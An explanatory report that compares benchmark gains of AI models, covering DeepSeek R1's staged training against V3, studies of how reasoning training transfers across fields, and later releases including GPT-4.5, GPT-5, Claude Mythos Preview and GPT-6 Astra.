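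DeepSeek built both models on V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, so pre-training can't explain why one scores higher. The models differ in their later training and in the length of their answers. On math contest problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of almost 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those that matched the reference answer or passed the tests. The model received a second reward for using the required format.

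The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer i earns reward r, its advantage is

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. For example, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

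R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. But it often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at writing, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand worked solutions. R1-Zero wrote them, and people and V3 helped to make them readable.
2. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, with a small extra reward for reasoning in a single language.
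3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, notes that this stage started again from V3-Base.
4. More reinforcement learning, for 1,700 steps. The last 400 steps added general requests, for which reward models (models that predict how good or safe an answer is) scored the answers.

Training therefore included general data only in stages 3 and 4. In stage 3, mathematics made up 49% of the examples, code 26%, and general material such as writing, factual questions and role-play 22%. Science and logic made up about 1% each.

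DeepSeek's verifiable tasks for reinforcement learning included 26,000 mathematics problems, at least 17,000 programming problems, 15,000 logic puzzles and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, mostly in chemistry and biology. Some of R1's gains on science exams may therefore come from practice on similar questions.

### Gains on 18 of 20 benchmarks

The table gives the scores DeepSeek reported for both models. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how often another AI model preferred the tested model's answer to a reference answer. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and FRAMES tests whether it can answer questions that require information from long documents. MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU.

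| Field | Benchmark | V3 | R1 | Change in points | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 40.6 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics | CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) | 43.2 | 78.8 | 35.6 | 1.59 |
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 7.1 | 1.36 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 65.9 | 29.7 | 1.23 |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 49.2 | 7.2 | 0.29 |
| Coding | Aider Polyglot | 49.6 | 53.3 | 3.7 | 0.15 |
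| Coding | Codeforces (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 895 | not comparable |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 12.4 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge | C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 86.5 | 91.8 | 5.3 | 0.56 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 84.0 | 8.1 | 0.51 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Redux | 89.1 | 92.9 | 3.8 | 0.47 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 88.5 | 90.8 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| Factual recall | SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | 5.2 | 0.26 |
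| Factual recall | Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0 | 63.7 | −4.3 | −0.19 |
| Reading | FRAMES | 73.3 | 82.5 | 9.2 | 0.54 |
| Reading | DROP | 91.6 | 92.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Language | CLUEWSC (Chinese pronouns) | 90.9 | 92.8 | 1.9 | 0.25 |
| Writing and chat | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 87.6 | 17.6 | 1.11 |
| Writing and chat | ArenaHard | 85.5 | 92.3 | 6.8 | 0.71 |
| Instructions | IF-Eval | 86.1 | 83.3 | −2.8 | −0.22 |

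R1 scored higher on 18 of the 20 benchmarks and lower on IF-Eval and Chinese SimpleQA. Outside mathematics and coding, it scored higher on 11 of 13.

The gains vary in size much more than the count suggests. They average 1.59 in mathematics and 0.38 on the 13 benchmarks outside mathematics and coding. With coding included, R1's non-mathematical gains average 0.41, less than half GPT-4's 0.98 over GPT-3.5, though the benchmarks differ.

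R1 improved greatly on coding contest problems but only slightly on real software tasks. DeepSeek attributes the small gain to having done little reinforcement learning on software tasks, because testing changes to real software takes so long. Even within coding, the gains were largest on the kind of task DeepSeek had used most in training.

The largest gains outside mathematics and coding were in writing and chat, followed by Chinese exams, science questions, long documents and MMLU-Pro. R1 beat V3 in every subject area of MMLU-Pro, with the widest margins in subjects such as mathematics and physics. DeepSeek was surprised that social science and humanities scores on MMLU also rose, and guessed that long reasoning helps the model understand the question.

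The mathematics gains also appear on a contest written after V3-Base's training data ended, so leaked questions don't explain them. On that contest, a 2025 AIME paper, V3 averaged 3.3 correct answers out of 15 and R1 averaged 11.3, a log-odds gain of 2.38, which is larger than the gain on the 2024 contest. DeepSeek also removed training text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question, but admits that paraphrases could have remained.

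### V3 as a baseline

V3 had already received some reasoning training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 to reproduce some of the checking and reflection patterns of an R1-series model. This probably helps explain why V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.6% for R1-Zero at the start of its training. The table may therefore understate how much reasoning training improved mathematics scores.

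R1 in turn reused some of V3's fine-tuning data for tasks other than reasoning, according to the supplement to the paper's Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The supplement also acknowledges that some web pages in V3-Base's pre-training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned some reasoning from them.

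To check whether reinforcement learning works without such exposure, DeepSeek tried it on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

Comparing V3-Base with R1-Zero is a stricter test, because the two models differ only in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. DeepSeek reports scores for both on eight benchmarks, all outside mathematics and coding. Scores rose on six of them, including CLUEWSC, from 82.7% to 93.1%, and SimpleQA, from 20.1% to 30.3%. They fell slightly on MMLU-Redux and from 58.6% to 46.6% on IF-Eval.

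The eight log-odds gains average 0.22, compared with a gain of 2.95 on AIME 2024 during R1-Zero's training. Even 0.22 may overstate the improvement in reasoning, because a model with only pre-training often fails to give its answer in the form a test requires.

### When each gain appeared

DeepSeek also tested R1 after each stage of training, which helps to separate the effects of verifiable tasks from those of general data.

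| Benchmark | V3 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| C-Eval | 86.5 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Aider Polyglot | 49.6 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
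| IF-Eval | 86.1 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 85.5 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After stage 2, the model led V3 by an average of 0.47 in log-odds on five exam benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, C-Eval and the three versions of MMLU), and its average lead was the same at the end of training. DeepSeek had used no general data by stage 2, so training on verifiable tasks was enough to produce the whole gain.

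In writing and following instructions, however, the model trailed V3 after stage 2, by an average of 0.75 on AlpacaEval, ArenaHard and IF-Eval, partly because V3 had already been through general training. The finished R1 led V3 by 0.53 on the same three tests, and most of the improvement came in stage 4, when the reward models were introduced.

ArenaHard is weak evidence of a general improvement, because DeepSeek's training resembled the test. To build the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers using ArenaHard's prompt format. But users also liked R1. A week after its release, it tied for first with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two unlabeled answers.

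The loss on Chinese SimpleQA may also come from stage 4, when the score fell from 66.9% to 63.7%. This stage included safety training, which can make a model refuse more questions.

The exam gains are surprising in light of *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which reviewed published results on chain-of-thought prompting and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Asking a model to reason step by step helped a great deal in mathematics and logic but much less elsewhere. On MMLU, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

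DeepSeek prompted models to think step by step on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, so V3 already had whatever benefit that instruction brings. R1's gains over V3 in the humanities must come from its training or its much longer reasoning. These gains suggest that reasoning training can help on questions where simply telling a model to reason does little.

### Training on mathematics alone

R1's stages can't show how far training in one field helps in another, because even stage 2 mixed four kinds of task. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated mathematics by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating correct solutions from a larger model, and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

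| Field | Benchmark | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement | Log-odds gain, base to reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 2.13 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 1.79 |
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 1.55 |
| Mathematics | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 0.28 |
| Planning | ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 2.76 |
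| Science | GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 0.61 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 0.48 |
| Medicine | HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 0.11 |
| Conversation | CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 1.26 |
| Commonsense | MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 0.31 |
| Made-up claims | HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 0.21 |
| Instructions | IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 0.04 |

Reinforcement learning raised all 12 scores, while imitation lowered seven. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 published reasoning models. Most of those that were strong in mathematics had not improved in other fields, and those that had were usually trained with reinforcement learning.

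The paper's transfer index is the average relative gain in a group of other tasks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, the index is 80% on other reasoning tasks and 29% on tasks that need little reasoning.

These percentages overstate the improvement, because a relative gain is very large when the starting score is low. ACPBench accounts for nearly nine tenths of the gain in the first group, and CoQA does the same in the second. The base model scored only about 10% on each, probably because it failed to answer in the expected form; GPT-3 had scored 85 on CoQA. On ACPBench, a third copy of the model, trained to imitate answers from the larger model's non-thinking mode, reached 69.3%, so better reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause of the gain there.

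Without those two tests, the average log-odds gain outside mathematics is 0.29, about a fifth of the 1.44 gain in mathematics. Transfer from mathematics was therefore real but modest in this experiment. The imitation scores of around 2% on CoQA and HaluEval seem to reflect badly formatted answers more than lost knowledge.

The ICLR 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* revised the explanation. It attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just written. In further experiments, this advantage appeared whether the training signal came from reinforcement learning or from supervised examples. Learning from another source's answers changes the model's behavior more, including on tasks unrelated to mathematics.

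### Small models and noisy tests

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 14 open models trained by reinforcement learning to the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Average scores rose by 3.6 points in the fields each model had been trained on and fell by 1.5 points in the others. Changes in those other fields ranged from a 28-point loss to a 46-point gain.

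For a fairer test, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field (mathematics, code or general reasoning). The mathematics and code copies improved by three to four points in their own fields and got slightly but significantly worse elsewhere. The general reasoning copy didn't improve significantly outside its own field either. When they looked at individual fields, they found that training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine.

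This experiment may be weak evidence about R1. The starting model had already learned from R1's outputs in every field that R1's third training stage covered, so the extra training had less to add. Mathematics scores also rose by only three points, so there was little improvement to transfer to other fields. Model size may matter too, since in DeepSeek's early experiments reinforcement learning produced no meaningful gains on AIME with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but worked much better with models of 32 billion or more.

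Another reason for caution is that a model's score can vary even when the model stays the same. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on standard mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance element in a model's answers. The standard deviation of the scores was typically 5 to 15 percentage points, and it was especially large on tests with few problems, such as AIME. Changing the hardware alone could shift a score by up to eight points.

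When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published methods under the same conditions, many of the reported gains disappeared. Reinforcement learning brought little or no significant improvement to small models that had already been trained on R1's outputs. Hu and colleagues' sample includes several of those models, so some of the models that failed to transfer their mathematical gains may have barely improved at mathematics.

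Noise of this kind can't explain R1's lead over V3 in mathematics. The lead was 40 points, and DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, well above the ten runs that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend. Noise is a bigger worry for small differences on small tests, such as the mathematics gains in many papers that followed R1.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that imitating good solutions generalised better than reinforcement learning, which appears to contradict Huan and colleagues. But Hochlehnert's group tested only mathematics and measured generalisation by performance on newer contests. A method can do reliably well on those contests and still make a model worse at conversation or following instructions.

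### Transfer improves with model size

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of smaller models on one large model's answers to the same questions. The large model, Qwen3-235B, answered every question twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. One model in each pair was trained on the answers with reasoning, and the other on those without. The team did this at five model sizes, with either 1.3 million general questions or 300,000 mathematics questions.

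The table shows how many points the version with reasoning training gained or lost on non-mathematical tests, compared with the version without it. The open-ended tests cover reading, conversation and following instructions.

| Model size (parameters) | General training, multiple-choice | General training, open-ended | Mathematics training, multiple-choice | Mathematics training, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
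| 0.5 billion | −6.1 | +16.4 | −14.9 | −23.6 |
| 1.5 billion | −0.2 | +23.5 | −8.1 | −12.5 |
| 3 billion | +3.6 | +12.5 | −0.5 | −11.2 |
| 7 billion | +5.2 | +14.0 | +6.6 | −6.1 |
| 14 billion | +8.1 | +8.1 | +8.7 | −1.6 |

Training on mathematical reasoning badly damaged the smallest models' general abilities. At 14 billion parameters, it helped on general multiple-choice questions as much as training on general reasoning did, and almost no loss remained on open-ended tasks. This trend makes it plausible that a model as large as R1 would score higher on exams after training in other fields. But these models all learned by imitation, and nobody has run the same experiment at R1's size.

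R1's results have a similar split. Its exam scores improved without general data, while writing and following instructions needed training of their own.

Boizard and colleagues also found that the reasoning versions took far more computing power to train and run, because their answers were 5 to 20 times longer. With the same computing power for training, a larger model without reasoning usually did as well or better. R1's lead over V3, which is the same size, therefore comes partly from using more computing power on each answer.

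### Training on many fields directly

Transfer accounts for more of the gain in some fields outside mathematics than in others. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this by separately varying the training questions and the scoring method. When a program scored answers by checking whether they were correct, performance on open-ended tasks such as chat soon stopped improving, whatever the training questions. It improved further only when a reward model scored the answers, and most when the training questions were also open-ended.

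Training on chat requests with a reward model transferred surprisingly well in the other direction, improving performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. The experiments used small models without long reasoning, so they may not apply to a model like R1, but the results fit the timing of its gains in writing and chat.

The best evidence shows no effect of reasoning on emotional support. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) originally concluded that reasoning training makes models worse at it, because o1, o3 and R1 scored about two points below chat models. The paper retracted that claim after 11 tests comparing the same models with reasoning mode on and off showed no difference. Comparing unrelated models makes it easy to mistake some other difference for an effect of reasoning.

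Most of R1's gain in writing and chat probably came from direct training, and most of its gain on humanities and social science exams from transfer. The gain in science is a mix of the two, because DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of science questions. The experiment by Huan and colleagues gives a rough figure of one fifth for pure transfer from mathematics, but it is based on only six tests of one model.

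Developers have good reason not to rely on transfer between fields. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes two ways to cover many fields. DeepSeek trained R1 on several fields together, as Alibaba did with Qwen3. The developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained a specialist model for each field and then combined the specialists.

Neither approach guarantees that every field improves. *CARE-RL* (2026) proposes a training method to keep gains in one field from weakening abilities in another. The choice of fields also matters. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) trained two small models on six fields, giving more time to the fields where training seemed to help the others most. The average score on 14 benchmarks was 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than with other ways of dividing the time.

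As developers train models directly on more fields, broad gains become easier to produce, but their cause becomes harder to identify. A model that improves in ten fields may have become better at reasoning in general, or it may have been trained on tasks from each field. Readers can't tell which from benchmark scores alone, and few developers publish results from each stage of training, as DeepSeek did.

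## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview: later releases set against the trend

GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models are famous because their gains seemed large, so we can't tell from them alone how unusual such gains are. Releases that were received less enthusiastically are a useful comparison, as are the strongest models of 2026, which are too recent to have a settled reputation.

### GPT-4.5: a larger model without reasoning training

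OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach, with a much larger pre-training run and no training to reason at length. It didn't publish the model's size, but Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of up to 4 or 5 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as GPT-3.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with the small reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting. The benchmarks include SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance software jobs, and MMMLU, which is MMLU in other languages.

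| Field | Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | Log-odds gain, GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 1.73 |
| Factual recall | SimpleQA | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 | 0.99 |
| Science | GPQA | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 0.77 |
| Coding | SWE-Lancer Diamond | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 | 0.47 |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 | 0.32 |
| Languages | MMMLU | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 | 0.26 |
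| College subjects with images | MMMU | 69.1 | 74.4 | none | 0.26 |

All seven scores rose. The gains average 0.51 outside mathematics, about half of GPT-4's 0.98 over GPT-3.5, though the benchmarks differ. GPT-4o had already improved on GPT-4, so this comparison leaves out some of the progress since then.

GPT-4.5 gained most in mathematics even without reasoning training, as GPT-4 had. A large gain in mathematics is therefore not a reliable sign of reasoning training. Scale may not explain all of GPT-4.5's gain, because OpenAI also used new techniques for training large models on data derived from smaller ones.

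GPT-4.5's most distinctive gain is in factual recall. It improved on GPT-4o's SimpleQA score by 0.99 in log-odds, while o1 had improved on it by only 0.36 and o3 barely improved on o1. Right and wrong answers add up to almost 100% for both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, so both models attempted nearly every question. GPT-4.5's gain therefore came from answering more accurately rather than guessing more often.

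o3-mini was well ahead on AIME and SWE-bench Verified and somewhat ahead on GPQA. GPT-4.5 was well ahead on SimpleQA and SWE-Lancer and slightly ahead on MMMLU. That is an even split, but mathematics and coding were the tests people were watching. According to Fortune, many early users said GPT-4.5 was worse at mathematics, coding and logic than reasoning models that were already available.

In OpenAI's three comparisons, human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o between 56.8% and 63.2% of the time, a smaller margin than GPT-4 had over GPT-3.5. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as too expensive to replace GPT-4o and wasn't sure whether it would keep offering the model to developers. GPT-4.5 improved modestly across many fields, and its cost and timing made the gains look smaller.

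### GPT-5 and the releases before it

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. According to 9to5Mac, it replaced GPT-4o and several reasoning models as ChatGPT's default, and switched automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning depending on the request. Many users and commentators found it underwhelming, especially for a new whole-number version.

Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It couldn't use the same tests for both comparisons, because most tests on which GPT-3 scored above the floor were saturated before GPT-5 was released. For example, OpenAI's o3 had already reached 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval.

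Epoch AI therefore chose separate benchmarks for each generation. To capture the progress people perceived, it looked for tests that people cited widely at the time and that the older model had struggled with. It measured gains in percentage points, and it calls the whole approach naive.

Choosing tests that the older model did badly on leaves plenty of room for the newer one to improve. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4 at things people cared about in 2025, but it can't show that the two generations brought equally large or equally broad gains.

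The baseline probably understates GPT-5's gains. Epoch AI had no scores for the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond or the hardest MATH problems, so it used a version from June 2023. For a mock AIME, it used GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, a more substantial update.

METR's time horizon avoids the problem of tests changing between releases, although it mostly measures software work. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. That is 5.2 doublings in about 33 months, then 4.6 in about 29. The time horizon therefore doubled roughly every six and a half months before GPT-4 and roughly every six months after it. Epoch AI judges both gains consistent with the long-run trend.

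By this measure GPT-5 was as much of an advance as GPT-4, but people had already seen most of the gain in the models OpenAI released between the two, including GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. If a 25-fold gain were split into four equal steps, each would be a factor of only 2.2.

GPT-5's lead over o3 on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about three months of frontier progress. Someone who had used only GPT-4o would have noticed a much larger change than a subscriber who already used o3, and reviewers were more likely to be subscribers. OpenAI has since released updates in even smaller steps, with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December.

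### Claude Mythos Preview: gains by field

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The table uses scores from the model's system card, which compares Mythos Preview with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Where Anthropic tested the models both with and without tools, the table gives the scores without tools. The olympiad and GraphWalks award partial credit, so their log-odds gains are approximate.

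| Field | Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 42.3 | 97.6 | 4.02 |
| Long documents | GraphWalks (following links in a huge network) | 38.7 | 80.0 | 1.85 |
| Software | SWE-bench Multimodal | 27.1 | 59.0 | 1.35 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 80.8 | 93.9 | 1.30 |
| Software | SWE-bench Pro | 53.4 | 77.8 | 1.12 |
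| Software | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4 | 82.0 | 0.88 |
| Software | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8 | 87.3 | 0.67 |
| Security | CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 67 | 83 | 0.88 |
| Images | CharXiv (scientific charts) | 61.5 | 86.1 | 1.36 |
| Images | ScreenSpot-Pro (finding buttons on a screen) | 57.7 | 79.5 | 1.04 |
| Images | FigQA (figures from biology papers) | 58.5 | 79.7 | 1.02 |
| Expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam | 40.0 | 56.8 | 0.68 |
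| Science | GPQA Diamond | 91.3 | 94.5 | 0.49 |
| Computer use | OSWorld | 72.7 | 79.6 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Virology questions with images | 48.3 | 57.4 | 0.37 |
| Web search | BrowseComp | 83.7 | 86.9 | 0.26 |
| Languages | MMMLU | 91.1 | 92.7 | 0.22 |

Every score rose. The five software gains average 1.06, and the ten gains outside mathematics, software and security average 0.77. That 0.77 is twice R1's average outside mathematics and coding, and not far below GPT-4's 0.98 outside mathematics. This was a broad jump for a comparison with the developer's previous model.

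Some of the smallest gains are on tests with little room left for improvement. Opus 4.6 was already above 90% on GPQA Diamond and MMMLU, and Anthropic thinks BrowseComp is close to saturation. Saturation is a weaker explanation for the modest biology gain, since the virology score was still below 60%. Anthropic also found only a moderate improvement on an unpublished RNA sequence design task, where Mythos Preview ranked in the top quarter of human specialists.

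The gain in mathematics is the largest but has the weakest evidence. The olympiad has only six problems, and a panel of three AI models, including Mythos Preview itself, graded the proofs. The contest took place after the model's training data ended, so leaked solutions are not a concern. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the same contest, so most of the gain was Claude catching up. The gain falls from 4.02 to 0.72 when measured from GPT-5.4's score.

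The gains in other fields also look different when Mythos Preview is compared with the best rival instead of Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was level with it on GPQA Diamond (science) and MMMLU (languages). On SWE-bench Pro (software), Mythos Preview led the best rival by 0.94, almost as much as it led Opus 4.6. It therefore advanced the state of the art in software but not in science or languages.

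R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) reports a median lead of 13.1 points over the best rival in the comparisons where Mythos Preview led. The 17-of-18 count is better evidence of consistency than of breadth, because Anthropic's results include four versions of SWE-bench and separate rows for the same test with and without tools.

Anthropic checked for leaked questions more openly than most developers do. It found signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some SWE-bench solutions. When it removed the suspicious problems, which made up 8% to 15% of each benchmark, the model's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Most of the CharXiv questions and answers had been in the training data, but Mythos Preview did better on 100 rewritten questions than on the originals. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro because it couldn't tell how much leakage had affected the score.

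### What was seven months ahead

The most dramatic claims about Mythos Preview concern security. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. In a later version of that test, Mythos Preview produced working attacks very reliably, although nearly all of them used the same two flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on self-contained hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

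Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This estimate covers only security. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index and compared the model's score with the straight-line trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead on the same index.

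Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known weakness, not whether it can find one. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code, so it looked at reports of real vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and older models might have found many of the same bugs with that budget.

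The evidence for a leap is strongest in security, but even there Mythos Preview did not clearly improve at everything. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that the model had advanced greatly at exploiting flaws, but that its advance in finding them was unclear, apart from fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

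Some of the first comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that performed much like GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The large gap between the models appeared only after testers tried the April version on harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### Anthropic's own index

For a measure of general progress, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic plotted its best models by release date, split the timeline at a chosen breakpoint and fitted a straight line to each part. It then calculated

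slope ratio = index points per month after the breakpoint / index points per month before it.

A ratio of 1 means that progress continued at the old pace. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Even the lowest ratio suggests that the pace of progress had nearly doubled.

This evidence of a gain above trend is not very firm. With the latest breakpoint, Mythos Preview is the only new model on the second line. Few benchmarks in the collection are hard enough to measure the model precisely, so its error bars are large. Anthropic admits that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make it look stronger or weaker. Since most of the benchmarks are internal, outsiders can't check how many fields the index covers.

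Anthropic refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models. It describes the ratio as relatively stable in one place, but also says the size of the bend varied significantly under these tests.

METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before its release, and Anthropic used their findings in its risk assessment. The system card doesn't include either group's opinion of the index.

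Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, which it keeps secret. That would fit a common shock, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi suggests instead that Mythos Preview is roughly what earlier trends imply for a model of its size and release date, and that the real break is that developers can make models much larger again. Similarly, GPT-3's scores were in line with its size, but it was larger than expected for its release date.

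### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On some tests it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for it and for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model:

- On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests research work on a computer, the score rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, a log-odds gain of 1.84.
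- On FrontierMath's hardest tier it rose from 83.0% to 97.6%, a gain of 2.12.
- On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, it rose from 18.1% to 41.4%, a gain of 1.16.

Scores in other fields hardly changed. The gain was 0.12 on a test of professional health questions and 0.02 on the life sciences benchmark LifeSciBench. On two software benchmarks, the gains were 0.84 and 0.07. The two models also scored almost the same, 61.2 and 60.9, on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from several benchmarks.

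The most striking score depends partly on the setup. OpenAI reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, up from 17.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used an adapter that let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and on the standard setup it scored 62.7% (Buntz, 2026, in *R&D World*). Even 62.7% is a very large gain, but only on one benchmark.

Google's Gemini 4 models show how much depends on the baseline. The first, Argon, scored 53 on the Intelligence Index in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That was 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's last model of the same class, and exactly level with GPT-6 Astra. It was a leap for Google and no advance at all for the frontier. (Artificial Analysis revises the index, so scores from different dates aren't comparable.)

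A month later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that Google had taken the lead. Carbon had the top score on four of the index's nine tests, covering knowledge, expert reasoning, science and business workflows, but did not lead in coding or office work. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that Google had released four models in seven weeks and that the latest, Neon, scored one point higher than Carbon. Neon would have looked like a large jump if Google had not released the other three.

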